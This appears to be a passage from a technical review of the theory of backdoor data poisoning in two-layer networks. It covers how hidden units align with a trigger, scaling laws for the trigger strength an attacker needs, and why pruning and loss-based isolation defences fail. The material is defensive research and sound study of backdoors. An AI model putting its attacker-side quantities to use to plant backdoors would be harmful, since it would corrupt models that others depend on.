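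Maennel and colleagues' argument applies in the limit of infinitely small starting weights. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves a version for small but finite weights. It assumes that |a_j| is at least ‖w_j‖ at the start and that H has no saddle points on the unit sphere. Under these assumptions, every unit either aligns with a maximum or minimum of H, depending on the sign of its output weight, or becomes inactive on the whole training set and never moves again, except for a few units that start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way. How small the starting weights must be depends on the data but not on the network's width.

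Alignment can also leave training stuck, as it did in the two-unit example. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for a regression problem with three data points, where all the useful units align with the same direction and then behave like a single unit. Two units pointing in different directions could fit the data, but training never reaches that solution, however wide the network is.

This suggests that very small starting weights could make weak triggers harder to learn, although I expect the effect to be less clear-cut in practice. Maennel and colleagues consider the limit of infinitely small weights too strict. With realistic starting weights, the first phase is shorter, and some units still point in other directions when it ends. Those units can become important later, once the errors have changed.

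Min and colleagues give a more detailed account for well-separated clean data. They assume that two samples have a positive inner product if they share a label and a negative one otherwise. Under this assumption, a unit with a positive output weight stays active on a target-class sample once it is active on it, and stays inactive on a source-class sample once it is inactive on it. The unit ends up active either on all target-class samples and no others, or on no samples at all.

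Poisoned data breaks both parts of that assumption. The poisoned point (−1, 2) has an inner product of −1 with (1, 0), which has the same label, and +1 with (−1, 0), which has a different label. A stronger trigger changes neither inner product, because v is orthogonal to μ. The conclusion also fails in the example, where the positive unit starts out active on a sample labelled +1 and later becomes inactive on it.

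More recent papers extend the alignment results to other kinds of clean data and training:

- *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) covers samples at right angles to one another. Units quickly switch off on samples whose label does not match the sign of their output weight, which splits the network in two.
- *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) covers training on one random example at a time. In a run with 1,000 units, the sign of the output weight again determined which way each unit turned, and the loss fell rapidly only as the alignment improved.
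- *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) covers networks with several outputs. The alignment phase lasts for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the size of the starting weights.

None of these papers analyses poisoning. Boursier and Flammarion's theorem is general enough to cover it, since the theorem does not distinguish poisoned samples from other data points, but someone still has to find where the maxima and minima of H lie for a given trigger. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes extending early alignment to networks with more than two layers as widely open.

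The existing theory of poisoned networks mostly doesn't address which units respond. Seddik and Seddik fix the direction of their single squared unit in advance, so training only sets its coefficient, which grows in proportion to pα² to leading order. Unlike a ReLU unit, a squared unit also has no off state. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* covers ReLU networks under gradient flow, and its theorem requires a minimum width, but this is to keep the poisoned input distinguishable from clean ones as it passes through the layers, not to ensure that some units can learn the trigger.

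### What a frozen output layer leaves out

Many analyses, including Li and Liu's, fix the output weights and train only the hidden ones. This keeps the output weights' signs constant and greatly simplifies the equations, but it omits the part of the mechanism that involves changes in the output weights.

Freezing the output layer would remove the term (w_j·x)² from the formula for a single step's effect on the triggered output. For the unit in the example, that term is 0.09 and the remaining one, a_j²‖x‖², is 0.05, so freezing would remove almost two thirds of the poisoned sample's immediate effect on its own output through that unit.

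Fixing the output weights also removes much of the feedback that speeds up recruiting. When both layers train, a larger output weight makes the hidden weights grow faster, and larger hidden weights make the output weight grow faster, so an aligned unit grows exponentially while the errors stay constant. With a fixed output weight, the unit grows only linearly, and an early lead over other units matters less because it no longer compounds.

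Training only the hidden layer also removes the separation between aligning and fitting. Min and colleagues first trained both layers of a 50-unit network on handwritten 0s and 1s, with starting weights of about one millionth. The units aligned with the two classes after roughly 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after roughly 3,000. When they trained only the hidden layer, the loss still became small, but the two phases no longer appeared.

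### Backdoor neurons in trained networks

Researchers working on backdoor defences have measured something close to recruiting and silencing. They compute a neuron's trigger-activated change, its average response to inputs with the trigger minus its average response to the same inputs without it. The change is positive for a recruited unit and negative for a silenced one.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* that removing the neurons with the highest trigger-activated change, the change in activation caused by the trigger, can eliminate a backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. Defenders normally have no triggered inputs with which to measure this change, and the team found that existing estimates from clean data often match it poorly. They instead computed the smallest shift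 in the last hidden layer that moves clean inputs into the target class. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, this shift correlated strongly with the true change.

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that common attacks leave prominent backdoor-related neurons, which weight-based defences can exploit. One would expect this if recruitment reinforces itself, because a few units with an early lead would end up with most of the backdoor. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) had already constructed a toy ReLU network by hand in which the trigger has its own neuron, with a much larger weight than the others.

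But backdoor neurons are far from completely separate from ordinary ones. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed the filters of backdoored image networks one at a time and measured the loss on clean and on triggered images. Some filters mattered only for the backdoor, but others also mattered for clean images. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that contributed equally to clean accuracy. The recruited unit in the toy example, which points along (9, 4), is like the filters that mattered for both, because it responds to both the clean target class and the trigger.

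Mixed units are a problem for one popular defence, which prunes the neurons least active on clean data. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested this defence on a backdoored model that generates molecules, pruning the model and then training it further on clean data. With 10% of the neurons pruned, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Pruning 30% reduced the success rate to 54%, but the share of valid molecules in normal use fell to 86%.

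*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports an even clearer failure, for clean-label attacks on spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by four percentage points left the attack success rate unchanged in three of the combinations of data set and network. In the others it lowered the rate by at most 28 points, with large variation between runs. The paper attributes this to the fact that a clean-label attacker never modifies the weights directly, so the trigger has to share neurons with normal inputs. That can't be the whole reason, because an attacker who flips labels doesn't modify the weights directly either. The toy model suggests a more specific reason. In this model, a clean-label poisoned sample sits at +μ + αv, so most of the positive units that respond to it are already active on the clean target class, and both kinds of sample train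 the same units.

Silencing creates another problem for pruning. A silenced unit contributes nothing on triggered inputs, so pruning it does not change the network's output on them. Pruning does remove the unit's contribution on plain source-class inputs, which kept those inputs out of the target class. To reverse the silencing, a defender has to retrain the silenced units until they respond to triggered inputs again.

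## When is the trigger learned before the real features?

A network trained on poisoned data has two patterns to learn, the features that distinguish the classes and the trigger that overrides them. Whichever it fits first changes the errors that drive learning of the other. The order also matters for defence, since several defences look for poisoned samples among those the network fits first. Li and Liu worked out how long each pattern takes to learn in their convolutional network.

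### A model with several clean features

In the toy model so far, every clean sample shares a single feature μ. Li and Liu use K features, μ_1 to μ_K, all of length ‖μ‖ and at right angles to one another. Each input consists of Q separate patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. A clean sample gets a random label y and one of the K features, also at random. Its patches then contain the following:

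- one patch holds yμ_k, the chosen feature with the sign of the label
- one patch holds strong noise, with a length of about σ_ξ
- the remaining patches hold weak background noise, with a length of about σ_ξ/Q

The attacker picks n_p source-class samples at random, replaces one background patch in each with the trigger αv, and changes the label to +1. All the poisoned samples therefore share one trigger, while their clean features vary.

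The network is convolutional, which means that each hidden unit applies the same hidden weights to every patch and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σ_j Σ_patches s(w_j·patch).

The output weights are all fixed at one. The activation function is s(z) = z³/3 for z between −1 and 1, and linear with slope one outside that range. It is odd (s(−z) = −s(z)), so a unit aligned with μ_k gives a positive output on μ_k and a negative output on −μ_k. One unit can therefore classify examples from both classes, unlike a ReLU unit.

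### Two equations and two learning times

We ignore noise for now. Let r_v = w_j·(αv) be the response of unit j to the trigger patch, and r_k = w_j·μ_k its response to clean feature k. Each patch moves w_j along that patch's direction, in proportion to the slope of s at the unit's response to the patch. For a response r near zero, this slope is r².

At the start of training every error is 1/2. Only the n_p poisoned samples contain the trigger, and all of them have the label +1, so under gradient flow

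dr_v/dt = ½ p α² r_v².

Feature k appears in about n/K samples. The clean ones push r_k up, and the poisoned ones push it down because their labels are flipped:

dr_k/dt = ½ ((1 − 2p)/K) ‖μ‖² r_k².

Li and Liu ignore the downward push because p is small, which leaves 1 − p in place of 1 − 2p.

Both equations have the form dr/dt = c r², under which 1/r falls at the constant rate c. A small positive response r(0) therefore reaches 1, where the activation function straightens out, after a time of about 1/(c r(0)). Random starting weights of size σ0 give initial responses of about σ0α to the trigger and σ0‖μ‖ to a clean feature. Up to a factor of two, the learning times are then

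- clean feature: T_μ = nK / ((n − n_p) σ0 ‖μ‖³)
- trigger: T_v = n / (n_p σ0 α³)

Whether the trigger is learned first depends on the cube of its strength, measured by its norm. Two of the three factors come from the gradient, and the third comes from initialization, because a trigger with a larger norm produces a larger response from random weights.

With σ0 = 0.01, ‖μ‖ = 1, K = 10, p = 0.05 and the factor of two restored, the network learns the clean features after a time of about 2,100. It would learn a trigger with α = 1 after about 4,000 if nothing else changed in the meantime, but it learns a trigger with α = 1.5 after only about 1,200. Each response grows very slowly at first and then abruptly, taking about half of the total time to grow from 0.01 to 0.02. When the network has learned the stronger trigger, its response to each clean feature is therefore still only about 0.02, and the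 cube of that is negligible.

These times apply to units whose response to the trigger starts out positive. Training also pushes negative responses upward, but the push fades as they near zero, so they never become positive. About half of the units can therefore learn the trigger, compared with a quarter in a ReLU network whose output weights have random signs.

### Why the number of clean features matters

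Having K clean features divides the gradient for learning each one by K, while the trigger keeps its full gradient. Li and Liu describe learning as a race between the feature vectors and the trigger, and adding clean features makes the network learn each clean feature more slowly.

The same reasoning gives a general rule: if a direction of length ℓ appears in a share π of the samples, always with a consistent label, the network learns it after a time of order 1/(πσ0ℓ³). The rule also covers memorisation. One sample's strong noise patch has length σ_ξ and appears in a share 1/n of the samples, so the network would need a time of order n/(σ0σ_ξ³) to memorise it.

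By this rule, the network learns the trigger first when

(α/‖μ‖)³ is far above n/(n_p K), which equals 1/(pK).

Li and Liu's theorem instead requires n_pα² to be far above n/K when the clean features have length one, so α is squared rather than cubed as in the heuristic. The table shows the ratio α/‖μ‖ at which the two sides of each condition are equal. An attacker would need a ratio well above that value.

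| Clean features K | Poison fraction p | Heuristic (cube) | Theorem (square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.71 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 5% | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.15 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The theorem's condition is stricter whenever the trigger is rarer than a clean feature, because the backdoor must survive after the network has learned both patterns. By then the activation function has slope one, so having learned the trigger first no longer helps, and the gradient contributions of the trigger and the clean feature compare as pα² to ‖μ‖²/K.

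### What the theorems state

Both theorems describe a limit in which the patch dimension d grows. They assume the following:

- The trigger and the clean features are all at right angles, and each clean feature has length one.
- The number of hidden units grows like log d.
- The product nQ²K is far below √d.
- The starting weights σ0 shrink towards zero, and the noise length σ_ξ grows, but more slowly than 1/σ0.
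- The training set has at least of order K/σ0³ samples.
- The poison count n_p is at least a constant and far below n.
- The trigger strength α is at least a constant and at most of order σ_ξ.

Theorem 5.3 covers training on clean data with learning rate η. After on the order of K/(ησ0) steps, the network classifies every training sample correctly. Its clean accuracy tends to 1 and its attack success rate tends to 0.

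Theorem 5.4 covers training on poisoned data and adds the condition that n_pα² is much larger than n/K. The attack success rate tends to 1 after on the order of n/(ηn_pσ0α³) steps. Clean accuracy tends to 1 later, after the same order of steps as in Theorem 5.3, and the backdoor remains. All of these statements hold with probability tending to 1 as d grows, and the step counts ignore logarithmic factors.

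The guarantee allows correct answers to have small margins, since the proof only shows that the outputs are at least of order 1/(log d)³ when the network first fits the clean data. The theorem also does not cover triggers that are too weak to meet its condition, so it does not establish that the network must learn the trigger first for the attack to work.

### The late stage

The attack can fail even if the network learns the trigger first, because clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones and the clean feature's contribution to the output could catch up with the trigger's. Let A be the total output from a clean feature and B the total output from the trigger. The network outputs −A on a clean source-class input and B − A on the same input with the trigger, so the attack succeeds only if B is larger than A.

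The flipped labels hold A back. Once A is fairly large, the net push on the clean feature is proportional to

(n − n_p) e^(−A) − n_p / (1 + e^(B−A)).

The first term comes from the clean samples and shrinks as the network fits them. The second comes from the poisoned samples. If A approaches B, the network's confidence on the poisoned samples falls, their errors rise towards 1/2, and the second term opposes the clean feature more strongly.

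With p = 0.05 and B = 10, the two terms balance when A is about 6.5, so a triggered source-class input still gets an output of about +3.5. Li and Liu prove a general version of this for their model, showing that once the network has learned both patterns, the trigger contributes more than any clean feature by an amount that does not vanish, up to logarithmic factors.

The same formula shows what happens when the network learns the trigger second. If B is close to zero, the clean feature stops growing at the limit described earlier, here an A of about 2.9. This limit rises with B, but only to about 3.6 by the time B equals A. Meanwhile the poisoned errors stay at 1/2 or more and keep pushing the trigger up, so B eventually overtakes A. Learning the clean features first also speeds up the trigger, because it makes the poisoned errors larger. In the earlier example with α = 1, these errors nearly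 double, and the network learns the trigger after roughly 3,000 instead of 4,000. In this noise-free model, a slow trigger therefore delays the backdoor but doesn't prevent it, as long as training continues for long enough.

In a clean-label attack, by contrast, nothing stops A from staying larger than B. The poisoned samples contain +μ_k and the trigger and have the label +1, so the network outputs A + B for them and their error is about e^(−A−B). Once the network has learned the clean feature, A is large and this error is small, so the gradient for learning the trigger nearly vanishes.

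### How realistic are the assumptions?

The requirement that nQ²K be far below √d is the furthest from practice. A poisoned sample needs at least three patches, for the feature, the noise and the trigger. With 6,000 training samples and a single clean feature, each patch would therefore need far more than 2.9 billion dimensions, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Li and Liu need the assumption because noise patches in such a high dimension are nearly orthogonal, which stops the network from memorising individual samples while it learns the features. Real image networks can memorise samples, so the theorem leaves out one way a network might fit poisoned data.

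The poison fraction p also has to tend to zero, so if K is fixed, the trigger strength α must grow without limit to keep pα² far above 1/K. The other assumptions limit how fast α can grow. It can be at most of order σ_ξ, σ_ξ must stay far below 1/σ0, and 1/σ0 can be at most of order (n/K)^(1/3). The number of poisoned samples must therefore grow faster than the cube root of n/K. A fixed number satisfies the general assumptions but never the extra condition of Theorem 5.4.

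Orthogonality is a milder restriction, and Li and Liu's heuristic argument still holds with some overlap. Orthogonality matters only because every unit applies the same hidden weights to every patch, so a unit that has learned μ_k will also respond to a trigger in another patch if the two directions overlap.

The assumption that all clean features are equally common and equally strong seems to matter more. Under the general rule, a clean feature of length 1.5 that appears in a tenth of the samples takes half as long to learn as a trigger of the same length that appears in a twentieth. If the other clean features have length one, the network learns the trigger after the strong feature but before the rest.

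The third power depends on the network. In a ReLU network with fixed output weights, a unit's response to the trigger grows linearly, at a rate proportional to pα², so the exponent is two instead of three. If the output weights also train from small values, the growth is exponential, as explained earlier, at a rate proportional to pα for a unit that responds only to the trigger. The starting weights then affect the learning time only logarithmically, and the break-even ratio is about 1/(pK). For K = 10, that ratio is 2 at a poison fraction of 5% and 10 at 1%, so fixing the output weights considerably overstates how quickly a fully trained ReLU network would learn a rare trigger.

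The three versions differ in how learning time depends on the trigger strength α. Halving α should multiply the learning time by eight in Li and Liu's network, by four in a ReLU network with fixed output weights, and by about two when the output weights train as well. Li and Liu tested the effect of trigger strength in a small convolutional network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 5s. They weakened the trigger by blending it with the original pixels and recorded the epoch from which the attack success rate stayed above 95%. Halving the strength multiplied that time by 1.9 at a poison fraction of 10% and by 3.5 at 7%. At poison fractions of 4% to 6%, the attack reached this threshold within 27 epochs with the full-strength trigger, but did not reach it in 80 epochs with the half-strength trigger.

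None of the three predictions fits the results well, because each gives the same factor at every poison fraction. All three do correctly predict that a weaker trigger takes longer to learn. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of triggers in image classification, found that trigger size contributed more to attack success than the poison fraction, which had almost no effect when the trigger was large. A larger patch is a longer vector, so this finding favours a power above one, although *SoK* measured final success and not learning speed.

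### Do real networks learn the trigger first?

In 2021, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* based a defence on how quickly networks learn the trigger. It tested the nine attacks mentioned earlier on CIFAR-10 at a poison fraction of 10%. For six of them, the average loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. Learning was somewhat slower for two attacks that manipulate a network's internal features. It was faster at larger poison fractions, as the formula for T_v predicts.

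*Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports that discarding the samples with the lowest loss does not work as a defence. Some poisoned samples keep a high loss even when the average loss of poisoned samples is low, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples, so missing even that many can leave the backdoor in place. After about 20 epochs, many clean samples also have a low loss. The defence therefore widens the gap between the losses of clean and poisoned samples. Whenever a sample's loss falls below 0.5, training reverses direction and raises it. Poisoned samples tend to fall below 0.5 anyway because the network learns them so quickly. The defender then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss and trains the network to unlearn them.

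In their BadNets experiment, Li and Liu measured gradients and losses as a deep network learned to separate aeroplanes from birds. The poisoned loss fell faster than the clean loss over the first five epochs. This agrees with the order in Theorem 5.4, but we cannot use it to test the formulas, because nobody knows how many clean features the photographs contain or how strong those features are relative to the patch.

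Wu and colleagues found the same pattern for most attacks in *BackdoorBench*, and the gap grew with the poison fraction and the trigger strength. Networks also rarely forgot a poisoned sample once they had learned it. The exception was BadNets, whose small patch may not survive data augmentation. The attack still worked, with a success rate on test images much higher than the clean accuracy. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* turned augmentation off because augmentation weakens backdoors, which would explain why it found no exception for BadNets.

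Wu and colleagues also found a case in which the defence failed completely. They had it isolate 500 samples under a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, and all 500 were poisoned when the poison fraction was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so at 10% the attacker has probably marked every image in the target class, which would make the trigger more common there than any natural feature.

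The most direct recent test of the claim is in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which ran existing defences on CIFAR-10 at poison fractions of 5% and 0.3%. The table compares the share of poisoned samples that the *Anti-Backdoor Learning* method isolated with the attack success rate on an undefended network.

| Attack | Poison fraction | Poisoned samples isolated | Attack success rate, no defence |
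|---|---|---|---|
| patch, flipped labels | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| patch, flipped labels | 0.3% | 2% | 99% |
| high-frequency pattern, clean labels | 5% | 93% | 99% |
| high-frequency pattern, clean labels | 0.3% | 1% | 70% |
| blended image, flipped labels, with cover samples | 5% | 0% | 82% |
| blended image, flipped labels, with cover samples | 0.3% | 0% | 51% |

In the second row, the patch attack worked almost perfectly with 150 poisoned samples, but the defence found only about three of them among the 2,500 samples with the lowest loss. Picking 2,500 samples at random would have found seven or eight. A second defence that builds on the same isolation step found none.

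After ten epochs, a randomly chosen poisoned sample was still more likely than not to have a lower loss than a randomly chosen clean one, though less so than with 5% poisoning. The poisoned samples were therefore easier to learn than the typical clean sample but harder than the easiest clean ones, as one would expect if some clean features are much stronger or more common than others. This is consistent with the formula for T_v, in which cutting the poison fraction from 5% to 0.3% makes the trigger about 17 times slower to learn and barely changes how fast the clean features are learned.

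Cover samples, in the last two rows, are training samples that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. Adding them reversed the order, so the network fitted the clean samples before the poisoned ones at both poison fractions. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a conflict in training, where poisoned samples tie the trigger to the target class and cover samples lead the network to ignore it. In Li and Liu's equation, a source-class sample with the trigger and its true label lowers r_v by as much as a poisoned sample raises it, so the cover samples' share of the training set must be subtracted from p. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time at a poison fraction of 5%. This is consistent with the late-stage analysis, in which a trigger learned second can still overtake the clean features.

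The conflict can also destroy a backdoor. When Guo and colleagues added cover samples to the clean-label attack, its success rate at a poison fraction of 5% fell from 99% to 2%. Because the labels were clean, the gradient toward learning the trigger was already weak.

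## Does learning features make a backdoor cheaper?

Hidden units can turn towards the trigger in the feature-learning regime but not in the lazy one, so a weaker trigger should be enough in a network that learns features. Seddik and Seddik quantify this in a very small model. As the poison fraction p shrinks, the trigger strength α needed for a successful attack grows as p^(−1/2) without feature learning, but only as p^(−1/4) with it.

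### A linear model with one squared unit

The model is

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

It is a linear model with an offset c, plus one hidden unit that squares its input. The unit has hidden weights u and output weight β/2. Seddik and Seddik call it a quadratic neuron. They choose u in advance and fit w, β and c by least squares to the three clouds of the toy model. With u fixed, the output is linear in w, β and c, so the fit has a single solution that they can write down exactly.

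Two numbers describe the data: the length S of the clean feature μ and the length T of the trigger direction v, both measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the noise has standard deviation s in every direction, S = ‖μ‖/s and T = 1/s. If it differs between directions, whitening first rescales the inputs so that the noise has variance one in every direction. A trigger of strength α shifts an input by A = αT standard deviations. The formulas below use the rescaled inputs and assume that v is perpendicular to μ after rescaling.

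Without poison, β is zero for any choice of u. The two clean classes are centered at +μ and −μ with the same noise, and squaring removes the sign, so (u·x)² has the same distribution in both. Least squares then gives f(x) = μ·x/(1 + S²). Its clean accuracy is Φ(S), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, or 93.3% for S = 1.5.

Poison breaks the symmetry if u points along the trigger direction v, because (u·x)² then averages 1 on clean inputs and 1 + A² on poisoned ones. A large square then indicates the label +1, so least squares makes β positive. If u is perpendicular to v, the square has the same distribution in all three clouds, and β stays at exactly zero however much poison there is. The general formula for β has u·v as a factor, and when u is perpendicular to μ, β is proportional to (u·v)². For a random direction in d dimensions, β is on average about 1/d of its value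 for an aligned one. A single frozen random unit is therefore almost useless to the attacker, and Seddik and Seddik treat the lazy regime as the case β = 0, a purely linear model.

### Why the exponent halves

The clean model's average output on a poisoned sample is −S²/(1 + S²), while the label is +1. The average shortfall is

R = 1 + S²/(1 + S²) = (1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²),

or about 1.69 for S = 1.5. Least squares tries to make up this shortfall using whatever features distinguish the poisoned samples. To a first approximation, it gives each feature a coefficient equal to the feature's covariance with the errors, divided by its variance. Let t be the component of the input along the trigger.

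- The linear feature t averages A on poisoned samples and has variance 1. Its coefficient is pAR, so it adds pA²R to the output on a triggered input.
- The squared feature t²/2 is larger by A²/2 on poisoned samples and has variance ½ on clean ones. Its coefficient is β = pA²R, so it adds (β/2)A² = ½pA⁴R.

The trigger strength A enters twice in each case, once when training sets the coefficient and again when the network receives a triggered input. The linear feature is proportional to A both times, so the two factors multiply to A². The squared feature grows as A² both times, so the factors multiply to A⁴.

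These contributions cannot grow forever, because the shortfall shrinks as the fit improves. If the contribution is D, the remaining shortfall is R − D, and using that in place of R gives

- without the squared unit: D = pA²(R − D), so D = R × pA²/(1 + pA²)
- with it: D = ½pA⁴(R − D), so D = R × pA⁴/(2 + pA⁴)

The second line ignores the linear feature's contribution, which is negligible when A is large. Seddik and Seddik obtain the same results from the exact solution by letting p shrink and α grow while holding pα² or pα⁴ fixed. In both cases the attack success rate is

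Φ(−S + F(1 + 2S²)/S),

where F = D/R is the fraction of the shortfall that the fit makes up. For a target success rate a, let κ = S(S + Φ⁻¹(a))/(1 + 2S²) be the value of F needed, and let k = κ/(1 − κ). The trigger strengths needed are then

- without feature learning: α = (1/T)(k/p)^(1/2)
- with feature learning: α = (1/T)(2k/p)^(1/4)

The table gives the strengths for S = 1.5, T = 1 and a target of 90%, which make k about 3.14. Seddik and Seddik write their formulas using π = 2p, the poisoned share of the source class. The last column comes from their exact solution for the aligned unit, without taking the limit.

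| Poison fraction p | Share of source class π | No feature learning | Feature learning, limiting law | Feature learning, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 7.9 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 25 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.005% | 0.01% | 251 | 19 | 19.4 |

Cutting the poison fraction by a factor of 100 multiplies the required trigger strength by 10 under the linear law and by about 3.2 under the squared unit's law. At p = 0.005%, the linear model needs a trigger 13 times stronger than the squared unit does. The advantage is much smaller at the poison fractions common in experiments. At 5% it is a factor of 1.3, while the limiting laws would give 2.4. The squared unit also amplifies a triggered input's noise along v, since (A + z)² = A² + 2Az + z², and its limiting law ignores this spread. The linear law doesn't have this problem and is already accurate at 5%.

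At a fixed trigger strength, the squared unit needs fewer poisoned samples. The two laws differ by a factor of A²/2 in p, and for α = 5 Seddik and Seddik find that with the squared unit, the success rate passes 50% at a poison fraction roughly ten times smaller. They suggest that this helps explain why attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, although under both laws a fixed α corresponds to a fixed fraction of poisoned samples, not a fixed number.

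### The ceiling on success

As the trigger gets stronger, F approaches 1 and the average output on triggered inputs approaches +1, which is exactly their training label. Squared loss gives the model no reason to go further. The noise along μ still spreads the outputs with a standard deviation of S/(1 + S²), so some triggered inputs stay in the source class. The success rate therefore levels off at

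Φ((1 + S²)/S),

which is 0.985 for S = 1.5. The remaining 1.5% are inputs whose noise makes them look like extreme members of the source class. The ceiling is the same with and without the squared unit, so feature learning lets the attacker reach it with a weaker trigger but does not raise it. It also doesn't depend on T. A larger poison fraction raises it slightly, to 0.986 at p = 5%.

Since S + 1/S is at least 2, the ceiling is at least 97.7%, so it matters little in practice. It probably results from using squared loss. Logistic loss keeps falling as outputs on poisoned samples grow, so with that loss a stronger trigger should push the success rate towards 100%.

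To first order in p, the poison has no effect on overall clean accuracy in either regime. It shifts the boundary so that the target class gains as much accuracy as the source class loses. For S = 1.5 and p = 0.5%, each class's accuracy changes by about 0.28 percentage points to first order. Seddik and Seddik's conclusion that the attack leaves a defender no first-order signature therefore holds only for overall accuracy. A defender who measured accuracy separately for each class could in principle see the change, though in this example it is smaller than the sampling error of a test set with 5,000 images per class.

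### Partly learned features

Between a random direction and perfect alignment, the unit sees only part of the trigger. Let h be the overlap u·v after rescaling, which runs from 0 to T. The part of the trigger along u drives the squared unit, and the rest, of length √(T² − h²), acts through the linear weights. Seddik and Seddik combine the two effects approximately as

F = E/(2 + E), with E = 2pα²(T² − h²) + pα⁴h⁴.

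In the limit of small p, the formula is exact for full alignment and for no alignment. For partial alignment, it agrees with the exact solution to within 10–30%. In the example with p = 0.5%, a half-aligned unit (h = 0.5) would need a trigger strength of about 11, compared with 6 for full alignment and 25 for none.

The squared unit takes over from the linear weights when h/T exceeds roughly (2p)^(1/4). This crossover is 0.32 at p = 0.5% and 0.1 at p = 0.005%, so a less well-aligned unit can reach it when poison is rarer. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image has a typical overlap of 0.018, far below both values. It reaches the crossover only when the attacker poisons about one source-class sample in ten million.

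### Would training find the trigger?

The p^(−1/4) law assumes that u already points at the trigger, and the main theorems don't cover whether training would turn it there. Seddik and Seddik address this in an appendix for S = 1.5, p = 5% and noise of equal size in all directions. They trained u together with the other parameters using Adam (a common variant of gradient descent), and separately searched for the direction with the lowest loss. Both methods gave the same answer. The learned overlap h/T was 0.95 for a trigger of A = 4 and fell to 0.64 at A = 16, because the best direction tilts towards the clean feature when the trigger is stronger. The attack success rate was within 0.03 of the highest that any direction could give.

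This is encouraging for the theory, but it covers only one poison fraction. At p = 5%, the region where the squared unit dominates begins at an overlap of 0.56, so the learned direction, with an overlap of 0.64, is only just inside it, although Seddik and Seddik describe it as well inside.

The appendix also minimises the population loss, the average over infinitely many samples. With finite data, training has to separate the trigger from sampling noise in every other direction, as in the gradient calculation earlier. Training could also start slowly, because the gradient for u is proportional to β, which is zero before the model has learned anything about the poison, and β grows only in proportion to the squared overlap. If β starts small and u starts random, both would grow very slowly at first, and more slowly the rarer the poison. Flynn and colleagues include sampling noise by letting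 the numbers of samples and dimensions grow in proportion, but their models are linear and have no hidden unit whose direction could change.

Competition from other features might also keep a unit from learning the trigger. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent on clean inputs. The true label is the exclusive-or of two features, which is a quadratic function, but the data also contain a linear feature that is spuriously correlated with the label. The linear feature eventually suppresses the quadratic one, and the paper proves that this is inevitable when the correlation is as strong as possible. This model has no trigger, and in Seddik and Seddik's model the clean feature is linear and the trigger detector is quadratic. If training favors the simpler feature there too, that would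 work against the detector, at least until the network has fitted the clean data.

### Feature learning or squaring?

The improvement from p^(−1/2) to p^(−1/4) also depends on the activation function. Suppose the extra unit is a ReLU, still perfectly aligned with the trigger. Its response doubles when α doubles, as a linear feature's does, so its contribution to the output on a triggered input grows as pA². If we repeat the calculation above with the ReLU in place of the square, the aligned unit reduces the required strength by a factor of about 1.9. This factor is the same at every small poison fraction, so the required strength still scales as p^(−1/2).

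Li and Liu's theorem is consistent with this. Their convolutional network learns its features, but its activation function is linear for large inputs, and the condition for a successful attack involves pα², not pα⁴. The condition is only sufficient, so the theorem does not rule out success under a weaker one. Still, it seems that feature learning lets a unit align with the trigger, and the shape of the activation function then determines how much the attacker gains. Several ReLU units, or units with trained thresholds, could form a more selective detector than one unit, so the exponent for realistic two-layer networks remains unknown. Seddik and Seddik leave general activation functions to future work.

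The other half of the comparison, in which lazy training means a linear model, is open to a similar objection. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, compared three ways of fitting a quadratic function with squared units and unlimited data. For a function of a single direction in d dimensions, such as the trigger detector (v·x)², their formulas give the following errors in high dimensions, as a share of the function's variance:

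| What training changes | Error with d/2 units | Error with d or more units |
|---|---|---|
| output weights only | close to 100% | close to 100% for any fixed multiple of d, but 0 with about d²/2 units or more |
| a linear approximation in the hidden weights | 25% | 0 |
| all the weights, without approximation | 0 | 0 |

The high errors in the first row hold as long as the number of units grows only in proportion to d. They disappear at about d²/2 units, because a quadratic function has about that many coefficients, and that many random squared units can reproduce any such function exactly. At smaller widths, a lazy network that trains only its output weights cannot build the detector, which supports Seddik and Seddik's simplification. But lazy training as Chizat and colleagues define it also moves the hidden weights slightly, as in the second row. Given a linear term, unlimited data and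 at least as many squared units as input dimensions, such a network could represent the same trigger detector as the aligned neuron and should follow the same p^(−1/4) law.

Full training needs only one unit where the lazy network needs d. It should also need less data, because a general quadratic function of a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million coefficients and the dataset has only 50,000 training images.

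### Experiments in the two regimes

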